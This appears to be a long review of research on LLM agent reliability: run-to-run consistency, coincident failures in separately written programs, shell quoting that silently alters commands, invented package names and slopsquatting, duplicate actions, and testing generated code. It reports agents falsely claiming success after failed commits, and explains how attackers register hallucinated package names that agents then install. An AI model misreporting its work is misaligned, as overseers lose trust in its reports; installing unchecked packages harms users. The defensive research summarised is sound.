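Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran 15 models five times on each task, repeating the whole agent session each time and setting the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 problems for general assistants, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The team used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

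Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and newer models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can approach a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

Five runs make an agent look more consistent than it is. If an agent has a 70% chance of success on every task, its true consistency score is 0.16. Over five runs, it will succeed or fail every time on some tasks by luck, which raises the average score to about 0.33. The small number of runs therefore doesn't explain the low scores. The consistency figures in an early preprint are best avoided, because Rabanser and colleagues later corrected a mistake in the calculation.

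They also reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Many models did worse on the new wordings, and their sensitivity to wording varied more than their sensitivity to faults in the tools. This makes failures harder to predict, because knowing exactly which orders cause problems isn't enough if success also depends on how the customer phrases the request. A saved script avoids some of this difficulty, because the wording of the rule can affect the model only when it writes the script.

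The researchers used one agent design for each benchmark, so their results don't show whether code would have made the agents more consistent. On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. A code interpreter could prevent only the wrong charges and refunds that come from bad arithmetic.

### The same tools with different inputs

JSON tool calls leave a clear record of what an agent did, so researchers can see where two runs begin to differ. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, finding an email and calculating the value of a shop's stock. The temperature was 1.0, and the simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

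The sequences of tools in two runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The arguments, the values the model passed to the tools, averaged 0.69. The final messages matched exactly less than 5% of the time. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", produced more varied arguments than clear ones.

Models succeeded 90.2% of the time on tasks where their tool sequences were more consistent across runs, compared with 61.2% on the others. Differences in tool arguments had no clear relationship with success, so Yagubyan regards them as mostly harmless, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice".

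The scoring weakens that conclusion. For the task of totaling the value of the electronics in stock, the published criteria require the right tools, the right product category and a number in the answer, but not the right number, so a wrong total could count as a success. Because the criteria require certain tools, a run that leaves one out fails automatically, which helps explain why tool sequences predict success. In the wholesaler's case, the invoice total is an argument, so a different value could mean a wrong bill.

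Yagubyan also found that 60% of the first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, and suggested monitoring those steps. But even the hard tasks needed only about three tool calls on average, which left little room for runs to diverge later.

The study covered only structured tool calls, so it doesn't show whether tool sequences or arguments would vary less in scripts.

### Matching characters and matching results

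The choice of measure can greatly change how repeatable a model seems. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, repeated prompts ten times on nine models at temperature 0 and compared the outputs character by character. The score is the number of positions with the same character, divided by the length of the longer output. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169.

Zhou wanted to detect whether a provider had secretly replaced one model with another, and matching text is a reasonable clue for that. It would be poor evidence that agents that write code are perfectly repeatable. Changing the minus sign in the last line of the wholesaler's four-line program to a plus sign alters one character in 172. The two programs match by more than 99%, but one produces an invoice for 123.66 euros and the other for 151.14. Conversely, adding a blank line at the top shifts every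 later character by one position, so the score collapses although the invoice stays the same. Even a perfect score would show only that the model wrote the same program each time, including any mistakes.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes comparing only the properties that later steps use. For an invoice, these might be the customer, the goods and the amount due. Two results count as equivalent if those properties match, even if the programs or messages differ. By this standard, some of the variation in Zhou's outputs and some of the 5% in the *Compiled AI* experiment may be harmless.

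The developer still has to choose the properties before running the task. If the list includes the total but not the tax rate, two invoices may count as equivalent even though one will cause accounting errors.

Mandl and colleagues also report Dhage's experiment on repeated agent runs in regulated work. Restricting the agent's possible steps, forcing it to use certain tools and checking its output had mixed effects on their own. When the software also checked the agent's plan against a fixed format before any tool ran, most setups became fully reproducible. An agent may therefore become repeatable without saving a program, although an agent whose plan has the right format can still apply the wrong discount every time.

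## N-version experiments: whether separately written programs fail together

An agent that writes a new program for each job may still repeat a failure if its programs fail on the same inputs. Researchers have measured such coincident failures since the 1980s, first in programs written by students and now in programs written by AI agents, and have found that separately written programs often fail together. Determining whether they do so more than direct answers also requires evidence about direct answers.

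### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The case for N-version programming originally rested on the hope that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in an experiment that they published in full in 1986 and recount in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. It checks a set of radar points against 15 conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and combines the results. Its output contains 241 yes-or-no values, and a program failed on an input if any of these was wrong.

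Each program first had to pass 200 test inputs. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on one million random inputs, which followed a pattern that Boeing engineers considered realistic. Six programs never failed, the average program failed on 0.07% of the inputs, and the worst failed on 0.9%.

Knight and Leveson tested for independence using each program's own failure rate. If failures are independent, these rates give the chance that no program fails on an input and the chance that exactly one does. The remaining probability is the chance that two or more fail, and multiplying it by a million gives the expected number of coincident failures. A blog post, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, gives the expected number as 127 and the actual number as 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations higher. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level,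 but only for this problem.

Voting among three programs still cut the average failure rate to 0.004% of inputs, about one-seventeenth the rate of a single program. If the failures had been independent, the rate would have been 0.00015% or lower.

Later accounts get some details wrong. Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the 27 programs failed at least once, but six never failed, so the correct number is 21. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the coincident failures partly to an ambiguous specification. Knight and Leveson instead explain that many of the faults were dissimilar and in unrelated parts of the programs, but affected the calculations that the programs performed for the same inputs.

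### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the student programmers in the experiment had worked too casually and that better development methods would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that they had let the programmers choose their own methods, and that these programs failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments.

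The critics also cited their own newer experiment, in which six teams wrote the same program in six languages. Among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that a vote compares outputs, so it matters whether the programs fail on the same input, which different faults can cause. Suppose one of the wholesaler's scripts applies the discount only to orders over 100 euros, and another checks whether the order still reaches 100 after the discount. The faults are different, but both scripts wrongly charge the full 100.00 for an order of exactly 100.00.

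A separate NASA project also supports Knight and Leveson. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method much like the critics', and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. The team ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and, like Knight and Leveson, rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics hadn't published the failure rates needed to test whether the programs in their six-language experiment failed independently.

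Another objection was that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if their wrong outputs differed and a real system could at least have noticed the disagreement. They replied that a system that produces no result has failed too. They also repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 yes-or-no values, where two wrong programs necessarily agree, and got the same results, so the objection made no difference in this experiment.

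The critics also considered the problem too small, because its specification was 6 pages long and the one in their own experiment was 64. But much of the longer specification told programmers which algorithms to use, which left less room for their programs to differ. The use of students is a fairer concern, and it applies to both sides' experiments. Knight and Leveson mention one participant with more than ten years of professional experience whose program failed together with one written by a student who had none.

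### Coding agents and the same specification

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, with 23 models in total and three programming languages (Python, Rust and Pascal). They asked each of the 69 configurations for one program, and 48 produced programs that passed 200 test inputs. Of the other 21, 12 never produced the required files, five crashed immediately and four gave wrong results.

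| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs without failures | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 700 | 387 |
| Worst program, failures per million inputs | About 9,000 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures when three programs vote | 40 | 131 |

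The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', but groups of three agent programs did worse than groups of three student programs. This comparison is rough because the 1986 inputs followed Boeing's estimate of real use, while the 2026 inputs were uniformly random.

The agents' programs had 429 coincident failures, 3.7 times the 115 expected, and this ratio understates how much the programs had in common. One program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for about three quarters of the expected number. Without that program, the expected number would be about 30. The actual number would still be at least 419, because each of the three languages had 419 coincident failures on its own and that program was written in only one of them.

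Changing the programming language made almost no difference to which inputs caused failures. Programs failed on 429 inputs overall and on 419 in each language, so at least 399 inputs caused failures in all three languages. Changing the agent system didn't reliably prevent shared failures either, as many programs from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs. The exception was Codex, whose 11 accepted programs never failed.

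### The wrong circle

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions, numbers 9 and 14, depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program must calculate the radius of the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead calculated the radius of the circle that passes through all three.

The smallest circle enclosing three points is often the circle that passes through all of them. This is true when no angle of the triangle they form is larger than 90 degrees. If one angle is larger, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it. The circle through all three points is then larger, and much larger if the points are almost in a straight line.

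For example, take the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5).

1. The longest side is 4, so a circle of radius 2 around the middle of that side encloses all three points.
2. The circle that passes through all three points has a radius of 4.25.
3. If the specification allows a radius of 3, the points fit, because 2 is less than 3.
4. The faulty program compares 4.25 with 3 and reports that they don't fit.

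Ron and colleagues print one such program, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in Pascal. It first checks that no two points are farther apart than the diameter of the allowed circle. In the example, the largest distance is 4 and the diameter is 6, so the points pass, and the program then calculates the wrong circle.

The failure region is easy to describe. The triangle must have an angle wider than 90 degrees, and the allowed radius must lie between the two circles' radii. The fault affected about 419 inputs in a million, too few for 200 random tests to detect reliably. Comparing the outputs of two programs with this fault wouldn't reveal it either.

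Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. That seems too generous to the programs in this case, because whether a circle encloses the points is not open to interpretation. Their other main example is a real ambiguity: conditions 3 and 10 compare an angle with a threshold, but the specification doesn't make clear whether to use the angle inside the corner or the one outside it. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic. But the specification treats two numbers as equal if they are close enough relative to their size, so the two readings can give different results very near the threshold. When they do, a program that follows a different reading from the reference appears faulty, even though the specification was unclear.

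### What a vote of three removes

Ron and colleagues simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

These results fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and other failures rarely coincide. A group of three would contain at least two of the 18 in 31% of cases, so groups of three would average about 131 failures (31% of 419). In this pattern, voting within a group removes either all of the shared failures or none of them. Groups of five would still average about 111 failures, so adding programs reduces failures only slowly.

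Much of the improvement from 387 to 131 comes from outvoting the one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs average 173 failures each, and by the same reasoning groups of three of them would average about 123. Voting therefore protects well against an unusually bad program, but much less well against a mistake that more than a third of the programs share.

The experiment doesn't show how often the same agent would repeat a mistake, because each configuration wrote only one program. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the Pascal program ten more times, it might choose the wrong circle every time or never.

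### Many programs for 224 problems

Nogueira and colleagues provide some of that missing evidence. They chose 224 programming-contest problems of medium difficulty, because shared failures are hard to study when nearly all the programs are right or nearly all are wrong. They asked 12 models to solve each problem in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, with three styles of prompt and five attempts for each combination. They then discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

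For each pair of programs, researchers compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails 4 of 20 tests and another fails 5, they should share one failure on average (4 × 5 / 20). On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected, and on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, 71.8% did.

A program counted as fully correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Single programs were fully correct 88% of the time, majority votes of three programs 90%, and majority votes of five 91%. To judge these gains, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would have helped if the programs had failed independently.

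| Programs in the vote | Share of the possible gain with three | With five |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |

If five programs had failed independently, combining them would have raised the success rate to roughly 95%. Combining programs from the same model helped least, so when one model writes a program again, the new program often fails on the same tests. This case resembles an agent that writes a new script every day more closely than anything in the missile experiments does. Changing the prompt style had almost no effect.

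Using different models doesn't always help. The best pairing of models reached 97%, but one of the two, GPT-OSS, reached 98% alone. A developer who can identify the best model may get better results by using it alone than by adding votes from weaker models.

The researchers also read roughly 650 partly correct programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. One problem was to work out which values on a grid are connected. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most failed because they used overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, instead of the actual layout. Comparing the programs' outputs could still catch some of these failures despite the shared mistake.

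### Direct answers fail together too

All these experiments compare how often programs fail together with how often they would if their failures were independent. To conclude that code makes failures more systematic, we would also need to know how often direct answers fail together, which is often.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models, adjusting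 for accuracy, and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

The missile experiments measured whether two programs fail on the same input, whereas Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and checked whether their answers matched. The outcome of a vote depends both on whether the voters fail together and on whether they give the same wrong answer.

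*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on questions with two possible answers and measured the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means the failures are independent, and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions. The average between different models was 0.40. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, so the models may have learned some of the same false beliefs from human writing.

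This correlation can't be compared directly with the results for programs, because the questions and models were different and a contest program can fail in many more ways than a two-option answer. Still, shared failures alone aren't evidence that code causes them.

### Harder inputs and the choice of baseline

Both kinds of study have the same problem, which is that "more than chance" depends on how chance is defined. Knight and Leveson and Ron and colleagues calculated the expected overlap by assuming that each program was equally likely to fail on every input. Nogueira and colleagues made the same assumption about tests, but considered edge cases separately to reduce the problem. But some inputs are harder than others, and Eckhardt and Lee proved that in this case even programs written in complete isolation will fail together more often than expected from their average failure rates.

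Rejecting this baseline therefore shows that failures cluster on certain inputs, but not why they do. The programmers may have learned the same bad habit, or the inputs may be hard for anyone.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much the measured correlation depends on this choice. They reanalyzed data from the leaderboards Kim and colleagues had used, applying a method from educational testing that assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty. Two models are likely to fail together on hard questions, so this method counts only the overlap beyond that as excess correlation. With difficulty included, most of the excess correlation disappeared on one leaderboard, where it became slightly negative for some pairs of models, and it fell substantially on the other.

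That doesn't establish that the models were independent, because nobody knows a question's difficulty in advance. Jo and colleagues had to estimate it from how many models got the question wrong. If the models all share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard and the shared errors will look normal. When the researchers analyzed only OpenAI's models, these appeared almost uncorrelated, but the correlation among them reappeared as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation.

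The missile programs show the same problem. If 18 of 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, we can say that those inputs have a difficulty of 0.375. Two programs would then both fail on about 14% of them by chance (0.375²), almost exactly as often as two programs drawn from the 48 do. The excess disappears only because we used the 18 faulty programs to define the inputs as hard, so the difficulty figure restates the shared mistake without explaining it.

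The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer who wants to know how often a vote will fail doesn't need to know why the programs fail together, and the simple baseline correctly shows that their failure rates shouldn't be multiplied. But to decide whether to pay for a second model, the developer needs to know whether the inputs that are hard for the first model are also hard for the second. A comparison between code and direct answers has to use the same inputs and the same baseline for both, and none of these experiments does that.

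### When the same model tries again

A failure is shared if it occurs in different programs or models, and repeated if it recurs when the same program runs again or the same model tries again. Unless a program is saved and reused, both code and direct answers can vary between attempts, but direct answers repeat their failures surprisingly often.

Begin and colleagues ran each of their models several times and found a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model. By their estimate, ten runs contain only as much independent information as 1.4 separate forecasters. We can also turn the correlation into the chance that a failure repeats. If a model gets a fraction m of questions wrong and the correlation between runs is ρ, a question that goes wrong once will go wrong again with probability

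m + ρ × (1 − m).

For Llama 3.1 8B, m was about 0.30 and ρ was 0.59, which gives a 71% chance of a repeated failure, compared with 30% if the runs had been independent. These direct answers were therefore far from random, although they were less repeatable than a saved program. The chance also depended on temperature. It was about 89% at a temperature of 0.3, where the correlation was 0.85, and about 68% at a temperature of 1.

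Written reasoning can make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and collected eight answers to each question. With reasoning on, two wrong answers from the same model were more likely to match, for both models on all five sets of questions. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. The models also got far fewer questions wrong with reasoning on.

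This resembles the earlier result for models trained to write programs, whose failures became rarer but more concentrated on certain problems. Here the models wrote no programs. A change that makes a model more accurate may leave mistakes that it makes consistently, whether it answers in text or code.

*Code Prompting* (2023) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers had an old model, gpt-3.5-turbo, answer the GSM8K school math problems once in text and once with a program. When the two answers differed, the model produced several more, and the most common one became the final answer.

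| Method | First answer right | Right after voting | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 81.6% | 87.5% | 32% |
| Programs | 79.7% | 83.9% | 21% |

The last column shows the improvement as a share of the original errors. Althoubi recommends this kind of adjustment because a method with fewer errors has less to gain from voting. Voting removed a smaller share of the errors when the model wrote programs than when it answered in text, which suggests that the model repeated the same mistakes more often in its programs.

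Combining text and programs in one vote raised accuracy only to 88.0%, barely above text alone, even though the researchers found little overlap between the two methods' errors. This is only one result from an old model, and the vote left out any question on which the first text answer and the first program agreed, including those where both were wrong.

The same researchers also tried five ambiguous questions, with 15 answers from each method. The ambiguity affected the programs' answers much more than the text answers. Comparing several programs may therefore reveal that a question is unclear, while text answers may agree on one reading and give no sign of another. Five questions are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that programs don't always repeat a misreading.

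## Records from real use: altered commands and invented packages

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the software that connected the model to its tools. In everyday use, a command passes through several other programs before it runs, and these differ between computers. Session records contain what the model wrote and what came back, but rarely what happened in between, so a fault in those programs can look like the model's mistake.

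### How a correct command changes before it runs

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 commands from 261 work sessions. Six developers at one company had used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on Windows over 11 weeks. The commands went to a shell, a program that interprets typed commands and starts other programs. Each command took five steps:

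1. The agent's software packs the model's command into a tool call.
2. A wrapper adds some text of its own and hands the command to the shell.
3. The shell splits the command into a program's name and its arguments.
4. The operating system passes the arguments to the program.
5. The program interprets them.

Each step has its own rules for quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks. Claude Code's commands mostly changed at step 2, where the wrapper passes them to Git Bash, a Windows version of the Bash shell. Git Bash turns each pair of backslashes into one and cuts off text beyond about 8,000 characters.

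Most commands contain nothing that these rules affect, so Yang and colleagues focused on "exposed" commands. In Bash, these are commands with an embedded block of text, a pair of backslashes or at least 1,000 characters. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 902 of 7,491 such commands, or 12.0%. Across both agents and both shells, 1,199 commands changed, or 2.5% of all commands in the study.

The researchers could check the outcomes of 663 commands that ran after losing backslashes. In 535 of these (80.7%), the computer did something different from what the model had written, and the agent received no error message. By contrast, all 11 commands that ran after Git Bash cut them off produced an error.

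These rates may not hold elsewhere. In Windows sessions from two developers outside the company, only 7 of 657 exposed commands changed. On Linux, none of 4,012 commands from nine developers changed.

### One altered command

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has to note which file contains the new orders, and the model writes this command:

```
python -c 'print("orders\\new.csv")'
```

Python reads a backslash followed by n as a line break, so the model correctly writes two backslashes to get one. Git Bash reduces the two backslashes to one, so Python receives `"orders\new.csv"` and prints `orders` on one line and `ew.csv` on the next. No error message appears, and the session's record still contains the command with both backslashes.

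Whether the change does any harm depends on the next letter:

| The model writes | Python receives | Python prints |
|---|---|---|
| `"orders\\new.csv"` | `"orders\new.csv"` | `orders`, a line break, `ew.csv` |
| `"orders\\today.csv"` | `"orders\today.csv"` | `orders`, a tab, `oday.csv` |
| `"orders\\paid.csv"` | `"orders\paid.csv"` | `orders\paid.csv`, as intended |

A backslash followed by p has no special meaning in Python, so the last case is the only harmless one, and recent versions print a warning for it.

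The failure follows a fixed rule and recurs on every run, so anyone who knows the rule can predict it. It can look like random slips by the model to someone who sees only the output, because two file names are garbled, one is correct, and all three would come out right on Linux. Unlike the missing line breaks in GPT-4o's scripts, this failure was not the model's own mistake.

Yang and colleagues count a command as changed if a program would receive different arguments, so they would count all three in the example. The 80.7% figure doesn't show how many changed commands led to a wrong final result.

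The length limit is harder to anticipate because the wrapper's own text counts toward it and varies between sessions, so a command that fits in one session may have its end cut off in another.

### Who gets the blame

Of the 47,828 commands, 426 failed with a Bash or Python parse error. To find out why, Yang and colleagues sent the commands through the same route again, but replaced the program that would execute them with one that only reported the text it received. They then used the shell's parser to compare this text with the original.

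By this method, the model wrote invalid text in 84 cases, and the route damaged valid text in 306. The other 36 commands failed inside another program that they had started. In all 306 cases, the error message pointed to the agent's own text. The agents recovered from 162 of these failures by retrying, gave up on 30 after further attempts, and did not retry the remaining 114.

The researchers also tested whether a language model could identify the cause of a failure from the session's record alone. Two people labelled a sample of failures and agreed on the cause of 102, of which the route had caused 56. When given each record in one pass, Qwen2.5-72B attributed 97 of the 102 failures (95.1%) to the agent's model. Other prompting methods did little better than chance. One correctly attributed 29 of the 56 route failures to the route, but also attributed 20 of the other 46 to it.

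Yang and colleagues describe the 95.1% as a share of "production failures", which is too broad. The figure comes from one judging method and an older model, on a sample that the researchers drew separately from each category of cause. The sample includes only failures that came with an error message, so it leaves out silent ones. The finding shows that a record of commands and results may not be enough to tell whether the agent or the surrounding software caused a failure, but it doesn't show that the software causes most agent failures.

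A fault in the software that passes commands to the shell can also make different models fail together. In a laboratory test, 13 models each tried three times to save a change to a program's code with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but the way the software started the shell damaged it, and only 1 of the 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent wrongly reported success. A majority vote among the 13 models would not have helped, because their commands were already correct.

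### Running the same command by two routes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuoteBench*, separated the two causes by experiment. They had models write commands for 56 tasks, such as saving a text full of quotation marks, and ran each command both directly and through an extra shell that interpreted the text once more. In another condition, the prompt told the model about the extra shell. GPT-5.6 Sol had these success rates:

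| | Run directly | Run through the extra shell |
|---|---|---|
| Command written for direct running | 94.6% | 30.4% |
| Command written for the extra shell | 55.4% | 91.1% |

The extra shell broke about two thirds of the commands that had worked. The difference between 94.6% and 91.1% is small because the model compensated by writing different commands when it knew about the shell. Those commands failed nearly half the time when they ran directly, so a developer who repairs the software but leaves the old warning in the prompt could make the agent less reliable.

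All eight setups lost between 55 and 73 percentage points when the same commands went through the extra shell, and the warning helped in six of them. Between 23% and 47% of the failed runs ended with the exit code that normally signals success.

This method finds only faults in the part of the route that it changes. When Yang and colleagues applied it to their own benchmark, it identified all 20 failures caused by Claude Code's wrapper but none of the 48 that occurred when PowerShell, another Windows shell, passed arguments to a program. One fault can also hide another. On a route with two faults, 38 of 69 failures appeared only after the researchers fixed the first fault.

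Code is especially vulnerable to such changes because it contains so many quotation marks and backslashes, but they can also affect JSON calls. When Li and colleagues inserted the models' commands into JSON without escaping the special characters, success fell by 52 to 66 points, but it didn't fall when the commands were converted correctly.

### Package names that models invent

Altered commands are errors by the software around the model, which changes commands the model wrote correctly. Invented package names are the model's own error, though how much harm they do depends on other people's actions. A package is code published for others to use. Developers and agents install packages by name from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and language models sometimes write the names of packages that don't exist.

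Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models, using prompts based on Stack Overflow questions and descriptions of popular packages. They then checked the package names in the samples against lists from two package registries. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist.

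To find out whether these mistakes recur, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced a false package name and repeated each one ten times. In 43% of cases the same false name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back, so invented names include both systematic and random failures. Some of the 39% may be less random than they look, since the model could have invented a different name for the same prompt.

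Models still invent package names when the randomness is removed from sampling. In tests of eight models, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of Python package names were invented under ordinary settings and 19.3% at temperature 0.

These studies don't compare code with direct answers. Only 7% of the outputs in Spracklen and colleagues' experiment contained an installation command, so the researchers also asked each model in words which packages its code or task required. A model that answers in text can invent the same package name, but an agent running code may install the package without anyone reading the name.

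In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. Earlier versions of the paper gave higher rates, partly because Churilov had used outdated lists and counted some real packages as invented.

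Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so the study doesn't measure how often a model repeats its own false names. But all five models invented the same 104 names. These made up less than 5% of the 2,282 different false names yet accounted for about 42% of all the false mentions. Switching models would therefore not prevent many of the most common mistakes.

### Why repetition helps an attacker

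If nobody has published a package under an invented name, the installation stops with an error. But anyone can register most unused names, so an attacker can publish harmful code under one of them. The next agent that invents that name installs the attacker's package and receives no error to signal the mistake.

When a model repeatedly invents the same package name, developers can test for the mistake more easily, but registering the name also becomes worth an attacker's effort. Suppose 1,000 developers ask a model for similar programs, and it invents a package for 50 of them. If it invents 50 different names, registering one reaches at most one developer. If it invents the same name every time, one registration reaches all 50, and the attacker can learn the name in advance by asking the model similar questions.

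Some of these names belong to existing packages. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a developer's own computer. Half of the names their detector flagged belonged to packages already on PyPI that were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Checking whether a package exists would not catch these, though a flagged package isn't necessarily harmful.

People seem to have registered few newly invented names so far. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 false names within about six months. One of the packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes reserve such names to protect users. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

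Known cases show that an attack could work, but they don't prove that anyone has deliberately exploited a model's invention. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, describes three:

- A security researcher noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent package called `huggingface-cli` and published an empty one under that name. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.
- A package called `unused-imports` contained malware, and its name resembles a model's shortened version of a real package, `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. Durnas says that nobody can prove what the attacker intended.
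- The name `react-codeshift` combines the names of two real packages. It first appeared in a set of 47 AI-generated instruction files for agents.

In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen registered `react-codeshift`. He is a researcher at the security company Aikido, which also published Durnas's article. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that 237 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub already referred to the package. People had copied the files and translated them into Japanese without checking the name, and some agents were trying to install the package. A model made the mistake once and reuse repeated it, as happens with a fixed program. Aikido sells protection against such attacks, but registering the package was a simple test of whether agents would install it.

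### Actions that may already have happened

Other failures begin with a chance event outside the agent. Suppose the wholesaler's agent emails an invoice and the email service delivers it, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent receives a timeout error, and if it tries again, the customer gets two invoices.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, list four situations in which an agent can misjudge the state of a task:

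- An action takes effect, but the confirmation doesn't arrive in time.
- An action takes effect, but the agent checks too early and receives old data.
- Only part of an action takes effect.
- An action fails because someone else has changed the data in the meantime.

They simulated these situations in two office tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. With the most frequent faults, an agent that simply retried after an error repeated an action in 72% of runs on the customer task and 76% on the invoice task. When the software first checked whether the action had taken effect, this happened in 20% of runs on both tasks.

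The comparison favors checking, because the researchers had told the other agent to retry without checking first. They used one model and 25 runs per condition, and set a 35% probability of timeouts. The results therefore illustrate how duplicates arise but don't show how common they are in real use. In a separate test, checking without retrying did at least as well as checking and then retrying, since each retry was another chance for something to go wrong.

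A script responds the same way each time an email service's confirmation is lost. If it always retries after a timeout, it will send a duplicate whenever the first attempt worked, unless the service recognizes the repeat. Someone can find that fault by reading the script, whereas an agent using JSON calls may retry on one run and not on another.

### How practitioners limit agents

Teams that run agents tend to reduce uncertainty by giving the agents less freedom. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 agents in regular use or on trial. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the model worked within a sequence of steps that people had set in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict automated checks.

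In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Some teams also restrict what an agent can change. For example, one agent investigates software problems but can only write a report, which an engineer reviews. Other teams test an agent's changes in isolation first, or give the agent the same permissions as the person using it.

Switching models can disrupt even these arrangements. One team kept older models running alongside newer ones because the newer ones could break its existing workflows.

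Pan and colleagues asked about practices and did not measure failures, so their survey doesn't show how well the limits work or whether they matter more for code than for JSON calls. Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and the data are from April to November 2025. Human approval also can't prevent every failure described here, because a developer approves the command as the model wrote it, and Git Bash may still remove a backslash afterwards.

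## Oversight: testing, reading and monitoring generated code

A developer who approves a single command has checked only that command. If a program stays in use, an overseer can test it on made-up orders before it handles real ones, read the rule it will apply to every later order, or have other software check it. All three methods require someone to know what the program should do, which is often the hardest part.

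### What a clean set of tests proves

Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from that use. The program passes all of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A clean record is therefore evidence against large values of p. At 95% confidence, the tester rejects every value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean tests, the tester can say that the program fails on fewer than about 3% of inputs, and after 3,000, on fewer than 0.1%.

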